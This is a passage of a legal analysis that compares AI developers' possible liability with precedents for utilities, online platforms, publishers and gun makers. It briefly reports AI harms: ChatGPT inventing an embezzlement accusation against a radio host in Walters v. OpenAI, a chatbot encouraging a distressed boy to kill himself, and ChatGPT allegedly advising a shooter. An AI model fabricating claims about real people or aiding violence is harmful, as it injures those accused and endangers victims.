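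*The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, a commentary by the law firm Knobbe, suggests that the decision may affect generative AI services. The decision should help a developer whose customer uses a model to infringe copyright, because a frontier model has many lawful uses and most developers forbid infringement. It helps less if the model itself reproduces a protected song, because the copyright owner may then accuse the developer of copying the song directly.

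The Cox decision has limited relevance outside copyright. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and Thomas did not want to extend the liability that earlier judges had added. Cigarette carriers lost because legislatures had expressly given them duties. In a negligence case over a shooting, a plaintiff does not have to prove that an AI developer wanted the shooting, and evidence that the developer knew of the danger may show that it was careless to do nothing. Sotomayor's reasoning would protect a developer less than it protected Cox, because a developer can see what a user typed and which account it came from.

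### Blackouts, surges and fires

Sam Altman compared intelligence to electricity, but electricity companies do not have general immunity. Their liability depends on whether they failed to supply power, supplied it in a dangerous form or started a fire while delivering it.

On 13 July 1977 most of New York City lost power. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant in Queens, had no running water because his building's pumps were electric. The lower court's opinion in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* recounts that he went to the basement the next day, thinking there was water there, and fell on the stairs. He had a contract with the power company, Consolidated Edison, for his own apartment, but his landlord had the contract for the basement.

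In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals held that Consolidated Edison owed no duty of care to a tenant injured in a common area of his apartment building during a blackout, even if gross negligence had caused the blackout. The blackout had lasted 25 hours and affected several million people. Judge Judith Kaye was concerned about the number of possible claims and wanted to keep liability within manageable limits. A dissenting judge in the court below had argued that the company could fairly easily have prevented the blackout and that a duty of care would require only slight care.

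Kaye's rule is easy to apply, but it can be arbitrary. The New York Appellate Digest describes a later case in which the injured person was a shareholder in the cooperative that owned the building. The court held that this did not make him a party to the cooperative's contract with Consolidated Edison, so the company owed him no duty of care. Paying customers fared somewhat better after the 1977 blackout. The company's regulated terms excluded liability for ordinary negligence, but a grocery chain recovered its losses by proving gross negligence.

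If an AI model that thousands of hospitals and businesses depended on stopped working for a day, a court might limit claims to customers for the reason Kaye gave, and the developer's contracts would probably limit those claims further. A court might also take this view if the model refused a request, delaying a customer's urgent work and hurting somebody else. But Strauss's injury came from a lack of electricity, so his case does not help a supplier when what it supplied causes the injury.

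In *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985), defective equipment sent electricity into a California home at a dangerously high voltage and injured a woman there. A state appeals court held that the electricity was a product and that the company could be strictly liable, so she did not have to prove carelessness. The court reasoned that the company was better able than its customers to prevent surges and could spread the cost of injuries among them. California courts generally treat electricity as a product only once it has reached the customer, so someone who touches an overhead line needs a different claim. Not all states treat electricity as a product. Ohio's Supreme Court held in 1988 that supplying it is a service.

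*Pierce* helps people harmed by a malfunctioning AI model more than people harmed by someone misusing a working one. Household current has a standard voltage, so a surge is obviously a defect. A chatbot that encourages a distressed boy to kill himself has malfunctioned in a similar way, and his family could cite *Pierce* in support of a product claim. But a burglar who plugs in a drill gets electricity with nothing wrong with it, and nobody would blame the power company for the burglary.

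A model that helps a burglar could resemble either a harmful power surge or ordinary current powering a burglar's drill, depending on whether the model should have refused. The electricity cases cannot settle this, because a power company cannot supply current that works for carpenters but not for burglars, while a developer can at least try to build a model that makes a similar distinction.

Power lines can also start fires before the electricity reaches anyone. California's constitution requires compensation when property is "taken or damaged" for public use. Owners normally invoke this rule against the government, for example when a public drainage project floods their land. In *Barham v. Southern California Edison* (1999), a state appeals court extended it to an investor-owned power company whose equipment had started a wildfire. The owners did not have to prove the company was careless.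 The court thought the public should share the cost of the damage because the whole public benefits from power lines.

This liability covers only property, so the families of people killed in a fire need another claim, such as negligence. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that the damage must come from a risk inherent in the deliberate design, construction or maintenance of the public works. In that case sewage had backed up into a dental practice whose owners had not installed a required valve, and the city did not have to pay.

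Investor-owned companies also object that they can share the cost with the public only if regulators let them raise their prices. In 2017 California's regulators refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge its customers $379 million for fires in 2007, because they thought the company had managed its equipment imprudently. Pacific Gas & Electric filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting that claims from fires in 2017 and 2018 could exceed $30 billion. Later that year the legislature created a fund of about $21 billion, financed by utilities' shareholders and customers, to help pay for future fires.

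An AI developer is unlikely to face this constitutional claim, because it does not run public works and cannot take land for its data centres as a utility can for its lines. But the wildfire rule shows how strict liability can work for an activity that society wants to continue. It makes the company pay strangers for damage that reasonable care would not have prevented, which is what Gabriel Weil wants for frontier models. When one of the country's largest utilities could not pay what it owed under the rule, which is the problem Ramakrishnan expects from strict liability, California kept the rule and added a fund.

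### Which of these features a frontier model shares

The telephone company's best defence in *Anderson* was that it had no part in choosing the words. An AI developer seldom has this defence, whether it runs the model on its own servers or publishes the weights. It trained the system that composes the answers, even though it does not choose each one. The exception is when a user supplies the harmful material and asks only for help with spelling or layout.

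Wells Fargo won because it had no reason to suspect that the box was dangerous. In *Cox*, Sotomayor also based her conclusion on the provider's ignorance of who was using the connection, though the majority did not. A developer that runs its own model can usually see what a user asks but not why, so it can rely on this defence when a question looks ordinary, but not when the user announces a harmful plan. A developer that publishes its model's weights knows almost nothing about later users, which makes it similar to Wells Fargo. But it is also similar to the sender of the box, because it made the model and had the best opportunity to test it.

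No general law requires developers to serve everyone, and a developer can close an account under its own terms. The telephone company could not simply disconnect Jackson, and the gambling statute protects a carrier from liability to a customer it disconnects. If Congress took away developers' power to close accounts, they would have a better claim to the protection the telephone company received.

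Unlike regulated utilities, AI developers also set their own prices. O'Riordan's *An Examination of the Application of Common Carrier Regulation* explains that regulated prices were a substitute for competition, because the early communications networks had economies of scale that left no room for rivals. A regulator that controls a utility's prices can also approve limits on its liability to customers, who would otherwise pay for larger awards through their bills. AI developers can pass on the cost of injuries without a regulator's approval, as far as competition allows, which weakens their case for a similar limit.

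Frontier models increasingly resemble utilities in how many people depend on them. Kaye protected Consolidated Edison because so many people depended on it. That reasoning would support limiting a developer's liability when its model stops working, but not when the model helps someone commit a crime.

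## What courts have held about platforms and publishers

A telephone company is rarely liable for what its callers say, because it has no part in choosing their words. Websites delete some posts, promote others and ban people who break their rules, and before 1996 that sort of control could make a company liable for whatever it left up. In 1996 Congress gave websites a stronger protection than Judge Witmer would have given the New York telephone company, since it applies even when a website knows what a post contains. The protection covers only words that come from somebody else, so it may not protect a company whose own software writes the answers.

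### Zeran and other people's words

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, with instructions to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts and could not change it because he ran a business from home. AOL promised to remove the post, but more appeared. By the end of the month, Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and after a radio announcer read out the first post, he received many death threats.

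In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran sued AOL for removing an anonymous user's posts too slowly, refusing to publish a retraction and failing to screen out new posts. He lost because Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider". Judge Wilkinson held that this bars any suit over a service's decision to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter someone else's material. The author of the posts could still be held liable if Zeran could identify him.

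Zeran's best argument was that AOL knew about the posts. Under defamation law a bookseller is not liable for a libel in a book unless he knows about it, and Zeran had telephoned AOL repeatedly. Wilkinson answered that a bookseller is a kind of publisher too, and that a service that receives a complaint must decide whether to keep the post, as any publisher would. He also worried that liability after notice would force AOL to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgement about it. Since AOL could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking one down, it would remove almost anything people complained about. Congress also wanted to encourage services to screen their boards, after a New York court had penalised one for doing so.

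Two parts of this reasoning apply badly to a chatbot. AOL faced more material written by other people than it could screen, whereas a chatbot developer's own servers produce the material. And if a court protects the developer when a chatbot invents an accusation, the victim may have no other author to sue.

### Who creates or develops the words

The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for the "creation or development" of information. A broad reading would cover nearly every website, since a site that asks for restaurant reviews helps create them. Courts have therefore asked whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

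The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose their preferences for a flatmate on the same points. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, held that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the searches based on them, because the website had built the alleged discrimination into its forms. The court held that Section 230 did protect a blank box for additional comments, whatever users typed there. In 2012 the same court ruled for the website because housing discrimination law does not cover a person's choice of whom to share a home with, so the questions were legal.

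A search engine can slightly alter other people's material and keep its protection. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search result placed the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. The phrase and his name came from separate cases listed on one page, and Google had joined the fragments with an ellipsis. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit held that Google had not created the material by shortening it.

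A company that makes a new product out of other people's information has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling against LiveRamp, which was accused of selling dossiers on individuals. The court refused to apply Section 230 because LiveRamp was at least partly responsible for creating the dossiers. Goldman dislikes the suggestion that merely "shaping" content is enough to lose immunity.

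If a user pastes a false review of a dentist into a chatbot and asks it to correct the spelling, Section 230 should protect the developer from a suit by the dentist, because the user supplied the accusation. It should also protect the developer when the model accurately quotes a review from another site. But if somebody asks about the dentist and the model invents a claim that she lost her licence, the model has contributed what makes the answer defamatory. A model that merges two dentists with the same name is harder to classify. Each fact comes from a real page, as in O'Kroley's case, but Google displayed fragments of a source, while the model writes a sentence making a claim that no source made.

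Developers can argue that everything a model writes derives from text other people supplied, either in training or in the prompt. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* responds that this argument should fail when the false information did not exist before the chatbot published it. It cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and are still liable for libel. The developers' argument is stronger when it relies on the prompt. If a user tells the model to write that the dentist lost her licence, the model has only worded a lie the user supplied. But the argument fails when the user asks for information he lacks, as does the similar argument about common carriage.

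### What judges and legislators have said about generated text

At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing or digesting content, and suggested that Section 230 would not protect it (GZERO Media, *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*). His remarks were not a ruling. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks the statute does not cover a chatbot's output (Brown, *Does Section 230 Protect AI*).

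Some of the closest rulings concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a California federal court refused in March 2026 to apply Section 230 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. That same month, the court in *Suddeth* accepted the defence because the plaintiffs complained about how Meta's algorithms had amplified material. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the *Bouck* court later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the claims. Meta therefore won without Section 230 immunity, as Roommates.com had.

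What a company uses the model for also matters. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts the advertising cases with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same federal district court held that a platform kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate users' posts. Under the test, a post's author remains responsible for the words when a model only decides whether to delete the post, but a model that rewrites an advertisement may add the false claim.

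Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill stating that AI companies have no Section 230 immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it. A lawyer told Fortune (2025) that Hawley had proposed the bill because he expected courts to stretch the immunity as far as they could. But Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen, lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026), reviewed the recent cases and found that courts have since become increasingly reluctant to dismiss suits over generative AI under Section 230 at an early stage.

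Opponents of that trend worry about cost. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, a law journal article, predicted that courts would deny immunity to systems that contribute materially to content, and that the added legal risk would slow the growth of generative AI. Immunity is also becoming less useful for ending a suit early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services large and small will have to fight long and costly suits before they can appeal. A small developer with a sound defence would have the same complaint. But the statute's wording leaves little room for immunity for text that a model makes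 up, and Congress would have to add it.

### Twitter and the Istanbul nightclub

When a company loses immunity, the plaintiff still has to show that the company did something wrong. The Supreme Court made this difficult for people who sue a platform for helping its most harmful users.

On New Year's Day 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one of them, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that allows suits against anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that the companies knew this and removed too little ISIS content, and that their algorithms recommended ISIS videos to people likely to be interested.

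In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. Justice Clarence Thomas took the test from a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a doctor. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods. She did not know about the killing, but the court held her liable because she had knowingly helped run the criminal business that led to it.

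The platforms had done nothing comparable for ISIS. ISIS opened accounts as anyone could, and the algorithms matched its videos to viewers the same way they matched cooking videos to cooks. Thomas described the companies' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". He considered how much a defendant knew together with how much it helped, so strong evidence of one could make up for weaker evidence of the other, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains. The evidence of both was weak in this case. The plaintiffs did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack, and they mainly complained that the companies had failed to act. If that were enough, Thomas reasoned, a telephone company could be liable for every crime its customers arranged by phone.

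A developer would have a good defence under *Taamneh* if a plaintiff could show only that terrorists were among its millions of users. The Florida State University case is closer, because ChatGPT allegedly gave advice that the accused man used in the shooting, a much more direct link than ISIS's general use of Twitter. The plaintiffs would still need evidence that OpenAI, and not just its software, consciously took part, and nobody has suggested that an employee wanted the shooting to happen. Gun makers have since used *Taamneh* successfully for much the same reason.

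The decision concerned only aiding and abetting, not negligence or defective design. Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's view that it was "narrow in important respects". Thomas left open the possibility that a supplier could be liable for selling a terrorist group goods so dangerous that the sale amounted to aiding a foreseeable attack. That might apply to a developer that knowingly sold a terrorist group unrestricted access to a model that can design pathogens.

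### Speed filters and endless scrolling

In May 2017 a car carrying three young men reached 123 miles an hour in Wisconsin, ran off the road and hit a tree, killing all three. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which printed the user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed that Snap, the app's owner, would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Parents of two of the victims sued Snap, alleging that it knew about this belief and about earlier crashes.

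In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a claim by parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash while using Snapchat's speed filter. The court reasoned that a maker's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from editing or removing posts, and that Snap could have met this duty without changing anything its users published. Snap had also created the filter itself. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash, but its ruling let plaintiffs avoid Section 230 immunity by suing over a product feature instead of users' posts.

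Georgia's Supreme Court extended the idea to bystanders in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022). A driver who was allegedly using the speed filter at over 100 miles an hour had hit Wentworth Maynard's car and badly injured him. The court held that a maker must use reasonable care in its design to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, even when the danger comes from someone else's deliberate misuse. The driver's recklessness mattered only to whether Snap could have foreseen the crash. The ruling is more useful than *Lemmon* to someone injured by another person's use of an AI model, although the plaintiff would still have to prove that a safer design would have helped.

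Lawyers for young people then applied the theory to core social media features. A woman known as K.G.M. brought the first such case to reach a jury in Los Angeles. She said that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Her lawyers criticised endless scrolling, which removes any natural stopping point, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. They did not ask the jury to blame particular posts or videos. Before trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled that a company could be liable for a feature that kept a user scrolling, even if the content she then saw also harmed her (Batt (2026), in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*).

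Meta and Google blamed the woman's family relationships and other parts of her life. On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. In June Judge Kuhl refused a new trial. She noted that she had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, and she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of what she saw there (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). Both companies appealed in July.

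Critics say the distinction between design and content cannot work. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. It argues that nobody would become addicted, so the posts must cause the harm. The example shows that the features need interesting content to work. But a casino also needs games that people enjoy, and one can still ask whether it was careless to remove the clocks. The objection is more serious for a recommendation algorithm, because its function is to choose content. A jury will struggle to assess the algorithm's design without thinking about what it recommended.

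The appeals court will have to choose between these views, as other courts already have. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claim that Meta had made its platforms addictive to teenagers (Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies*, 2026). But a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

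Social media companies have been settling. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve suits by nearly every state and territory, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, involving two more teenagers, ended during jury selection when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The settlements give some indication of the companies' financial risk, but they create no precedent.

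Batt, whose organisation has brought several suits against AI companies, thinks plaintiffs will find it easier to sue over chatbots than over social media because no other user wrote the harmful words. That is right about Section 230, but the companies may still have a First Amendment defence because the words could count as their own speech.

### Claiming the feed as one's own speech

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop the largest social media companies from removing or demoting certain posts. Texas described the platforms as common carriers. Trade groups for the platforms sued, arguing that a company that selects and arranges posts exercises editorial judgement, as a newspaper does.

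In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, largely accepted the platforms' argument about their main feeds. She treated compiling and curating other people's speech under a company's own standards as expression that the First Amendment protects. She did not rule on feeds that respond only to what users do online. In the same case, Justice Barrett raised the question about language models that Judge Conway later quoted in *Garcia*.

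Eight weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on it to rule against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's For You Page had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. The court reasoned that if a company's selection of videos is its own expression under the First Amendment, its recommendations are also its own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only for information that others provide. The court noted that Nylah had not searched for the video and suggested that TikTok might have been immune if she had.

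Platforms seem to claim the feed as their own speech when a state wants to control it and as other people's when a parent sues, but the two claims are consistent, at least under Wilkinson's reading of Section 230. A newspaper's choice of letters to print is its own expression even though readers wrote the letters, and on his reading Section 230 protects services that make this kind of choice. The appeals court that decided *Zeran* took this approach in 2025, when it rejected a suit over a racist murderer whom Facebook's algorithm had allegedly radicalised. The two courts now disagree about recommendations.

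An AI developer cannot argue, as a newspaper can about readers' letters, that it selected text other people wrote, because its own model composed the text. If the developer tells a court that the model's answers are its own protected speech, it more or less admits that Section 230 doesn't cover them. Its First Amendment claim is weak if it says the answers are nobody's speech, except on behalf of users who want to read them. The developer could use *Moody* to defend against a law dictating the model's political views, since training a model to follow a company's rules about what to say resembles the curation that Kagan described. *Moody* would help much less against a claim that a missing age check had hurt a child.

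### Mushrooms, flight charts and a murder manual

Book publishers have no equivalent of Section 230, but they usually win when they are sued over dangerous information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, the two readers who sued had both needed liver transplants. Besides their product claim, they argued that Putnam was negligent in not checking the book. The Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes. It was concerned that the threat of such suits would discourage people from sharing ideas.

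Putnam had bought copies of the book from a British publisher and distributed them, but had not written or edited it. An AI developer plays a much larger part in its model's answers, which makes it more like the book's authors, whom the plaintiffs had not sued. But the concern about ideas also applies to AI developers. If a developer had to guarantee every answer about wild plants, it might train its model not to discuss them.

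Makers of flight charts have fared worse in court than other publishers. In 1964 an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas, killing all 29 people aboard. The approach chart, made by Jeppesen, had two diagrams that appeared to be drawn to the same scale, though one covered three miles and the other fifteen. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) the Ninth Circuit treated the chart as a defective product, although each number on it was correct. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) it upheld a verdict against Jeppesen for a chart that accurately showed a faulty government procedure. A developer whose model repeats a dangerous error from its training data might also be held liable, even though the error came from someone else.

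The *Winter* court reconciled these cases by comparing a chart to a compass. A pilot uses the chart as an instrument, while the reader of a mushroom book takes in ideas and judges them. The court added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. By that reasoning, a model discussing the history of mushroom poisoning resembles the book, and one that converts a patient's blood sugar reading into a dose of insulin resembles the chart. The same model may do both, so a court could ask whether the developer expected people to act on the answer without checking it. The developer's advertising would be good evidence of that.

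In both kinds of case the danger came from mistakes, but a murder manual is dangerous because it is accurate. In 1993 James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The boy's father, who wanted to inherit the money from his son's medical settlement, had hired Perry. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual from Paladin Press, and followed many of its instructions, including those on choosing a rifle and making a silencer.

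Two days before *Zeran*, the same appeals court held in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) that the First Amendment did not bar the families' suit. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its argument, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book to plan murders. That made it a case of aiding and abetting through words. The judges suggested that the First Amendment might protect a publisher that merely foresaw misuse. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

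Developers forbid murder planning and train their models to refuse it, so a plaintiff would find it very hard to show the intention that Paladin conceded. But their models can do more harm than *Hit Man* in one respect, because a model can adapt its advice to a particular victim and answer the killer's questions as they arise. A court would not consider that difference if liability depended on intention, but it might in a negligence case, because a careful company would think about how much its product adds to what a killer could learn from a library.

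### The radio host and the invented lawsuit

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court decided whether a developer was liable for a falsehood its model generated. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages he pasted from the complaint. When he gave it a link, it first replied that it could not open the page, then described a complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

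Walters sued for defamation and lost before trial. Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had replied that it could not read the page. Walters was also a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the answer was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Cason found that he had shown neither this nor ordinary negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors, and Walters had not shown what a more careful developer would have done. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

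The ruling did not depend on Section 230. Cason treated the case as an ordinary defamation dispute and considered how careful the company had been, much as Ayres and Balkin would. The facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI because the only reader was a sceptical journalist who already had the real document. A job applicant would have a stronger claim if an employer asked about her, believed a similar story and rejected her. She would have suffered a real loss and, if she were not a public figure, would have to meet a lower standard of fault. A general warning about errors should count for less in her case, since she never saw it and the employer may have ignored it, as people ignore most warnings. *Walters* is a trial court decision, so it does not oblige another judge to rule against her.

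### Host, publisher or designer

A developer is a host when the harmful material comes from somebody else, such as a libel that a user pastes in for correction or a website that the model quotes accurately. Section 230 ought to protect the developer in both cases. Such uses are a small part of what people do with frontier models.

When a model makes false statements about real people, its developer is closer to a publisher, and closer still to an author. Defamation law already has rules about who must prove what, and in *Walters* a court applied them to a chatbot by examining the care its developer had taken. The comparison fits poorly when the complaint is about help with a crime. A publisher can read a manuscript before deciding to print it, but no editor at OpenAI chose the words about ammunition. The company had made its decisions earlier, about training, filters, monitoring and which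 users to allow.

Those are a designer's decisions, so *Lemmon* and *Maynard* are better guides than *Zeran* or *Winter* to third-party misuse and to the harm that long conversations do to a vulnerable user. But not every dangerous answer is a defect. When an answer contains only general information that any library has, the reasons for protecting Putnam still apply, and a plaintiff should have to identify a safeguard that would have prevented the harm without preventing the model from answering any questions on the subject.

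The comparisons to platforms and publishers are even weaker for open-weight models. When someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer neither hosts the conversation nor publishes the answer, and Section 230, which protects online services and their users, does not obviously apply. The developer's role is limited to designing the model and deciding to release it.

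## What courts have held about firearms makers

A gun maker has about as much control over a pistol it has sold as a developer has over a model whose weights it has published. The maker chose the design and decided to sell the gun, but other people decide how to use it. American courts have disagreed for decades over whether gun makers owe anything to people shot by criminals, and the makers have usually won. They won some cases under ordinary negligence law, which applies to AI developers too, and others under a 2005 statute that protects only the gun trade.

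### Guns that worked too well

In 1995, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers. The plaintiffs argued that the makers oversupplied states with weak gun laws, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in stricter states such as New York, and did nothing to make their distributors sell more carefully. Stephen Fox, whose friend had shot him and left him permanently disabled, later joined the suit. Nobody found the gun, and the friend could not remember how he got it, though other evidence suggested that he had bought it out of the trunk of a car.

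A federal jury found that 15 of the 25 makers who went to trial had distributed their guns carelessly. It awarded about $4 million in damages, all to Fox and his mother. Since nobody knew who had made the gun, three companies each owed a percentage of the damages equal to their share of the national handgun market. Beretta owed 6.03 per cent, or $241,000, and American Arms owed 0.23 per cent, or $9,000.

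The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed any of this. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals held that the makers had owed Fox no duty of care in how they marketed their guns, and that liability could not be divided among them by market share. Judge Richard Wesley cited *Strauss*, the blackout case, and raised the same concern about unlimited claims, since thousands of gunshot victims a year could have sued. Guns passed through at least a distributor and a dealer before a shooting, and often through several later owners or a thief. Foreseeable harm alone did not create a duty, and people generally have no duty to control what others do. The exceptions are relationships such as employer and employee, or carrier and passenger, which put the defendant in the best position to prevent the harm and limit who can sue.

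The plaintiffs' evidence was also thin. They could not show that different marketing would have kept the gun from Fox's friend. Their proposals, such as supplying only dealers with a proper shop, would have stopped many lawful sales, and the plaintiffs had no figures showing that the excluded dealers supplied more crime guns. They also wanted makers to find corrupt dealers by studying the requests that federal agents send when they trace a crime gun. But the agents did not tell makers why they were asking or what they found, and the plaintiffs' own experts thought that makers who investigated might endanger undercover officers. Wesley said the problem with the guns was "that they work too well", so a claim of defective design could not help the plaintiffs either.

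He left open the possibility that a maker might have a duty not to supply a distributor that it knew, or had reason to know, was regularly selling large numbers of guns to traffickers.

A developer of open-weight models could use nearly all of this reasoning. Many strangers also stand between the developer and the victim, and a court that followed Wesley would weigh honest users' loss of access against any new duty. But *Hamilton* is only New York law. Ohio's supreme court let Cincinnati's suit against gun makers go ahead in 2002, and Indiana's did the same for Gary's in 2003. By then dozens of cities and counties had sued, and the industry turned to Congress.

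### The 2005 statute

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It forbids any state or federal court to hear a civil suit against a maker or seller of guns or ammunition over harm from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of them, and it told courts to dismiss the suits then pending. It has six exceptions:

- A victim can sue a person convicted of knowingly transferring a gun for use in a serious crime.
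- A victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller should know is likely to misuse it, or for negligence per se, which means carelessness shown by the breach of a safety law.
- A victim can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the breach was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception.
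- A buyer can sue for breach of contract or warranty.
- An injured person can sue over a defect in design or manufacture. But if the shot was a deliberate act that amounted to a crime, the statute treats that act as the only proximate cause.
- The US attorney general can enforce the federal gun laws.

The clause about criminal acts greatly narrows the design exception. In a 2009 Illinois case, a boy took the magazine out of his father's pistol, thinking this had unloaded it, and then shot and killed a friend. The friend's parents argued that a safer design would have prevented the shooting. The state's supreme court held that the Act barred the claim because the boy had pulled the trigger on purpose and a juvenile court had found he committed an offence.

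No statute gives AI developers similar protection. If one did, the design claims over the Florida State University shooting would end at once, because the shooting was a crime. As the law stands, the plaintiffs can argue that the crime was foreseeable and that OpenAI should have designed its product to guard against it. Courts cannot apply the gun statute to AI because it covers only guns, ammunition and their component parts. A judge ruled in October 2026 that it does not even cover magazines (Knighton, 2026, *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA*). Some in Congress want to widen the statute. A discussion draft from Senator John Curtis's office, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would rewrite its definitions and again order courts to dismiss pending suits.

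The other rules governing the gun trade bear on whether AI developers should get a similar immunity. The Act protects only makers with a federal licence, and dealers must keep records and run background checks, whereas no American developer needs a licence to train a model. One of the Act's stated purposes is also to preserve citizens' access to guns for lawful uses, which has a constitutional basis that access to a chatbot may lack. Congress excluded guns from the consumer product safety law in the 1970s, so no federal agency sets general safety standards for their design, and since 2005 lawsuits have seldom filled that large gap. Copying the gun statute for AI would leave the same gap unless Congress also gave a regulator power over how developers design their models.

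### Mexico's case against seven manufacturers

Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year. Its government says that up to 90 per cent of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American makers, including Smith & Wesson, Colt and Glock, for failing to take reasonable care to keep their guns away from traffickers.

The 2005 Act plainly bars that claim, so Mexico relied on the predicate exception. Federal law treats a person who aids and abets a federal crime as if he had committed it. If the makers had helped dealers to break the gun laws, they had broken those laws themselves. Mexico alleged that they had helped in three ways:

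- They went on supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers.
- They put no controls on dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales or on sales from home.
- They designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels, such as a Colt pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, and used serial numbers that criminals could remove.

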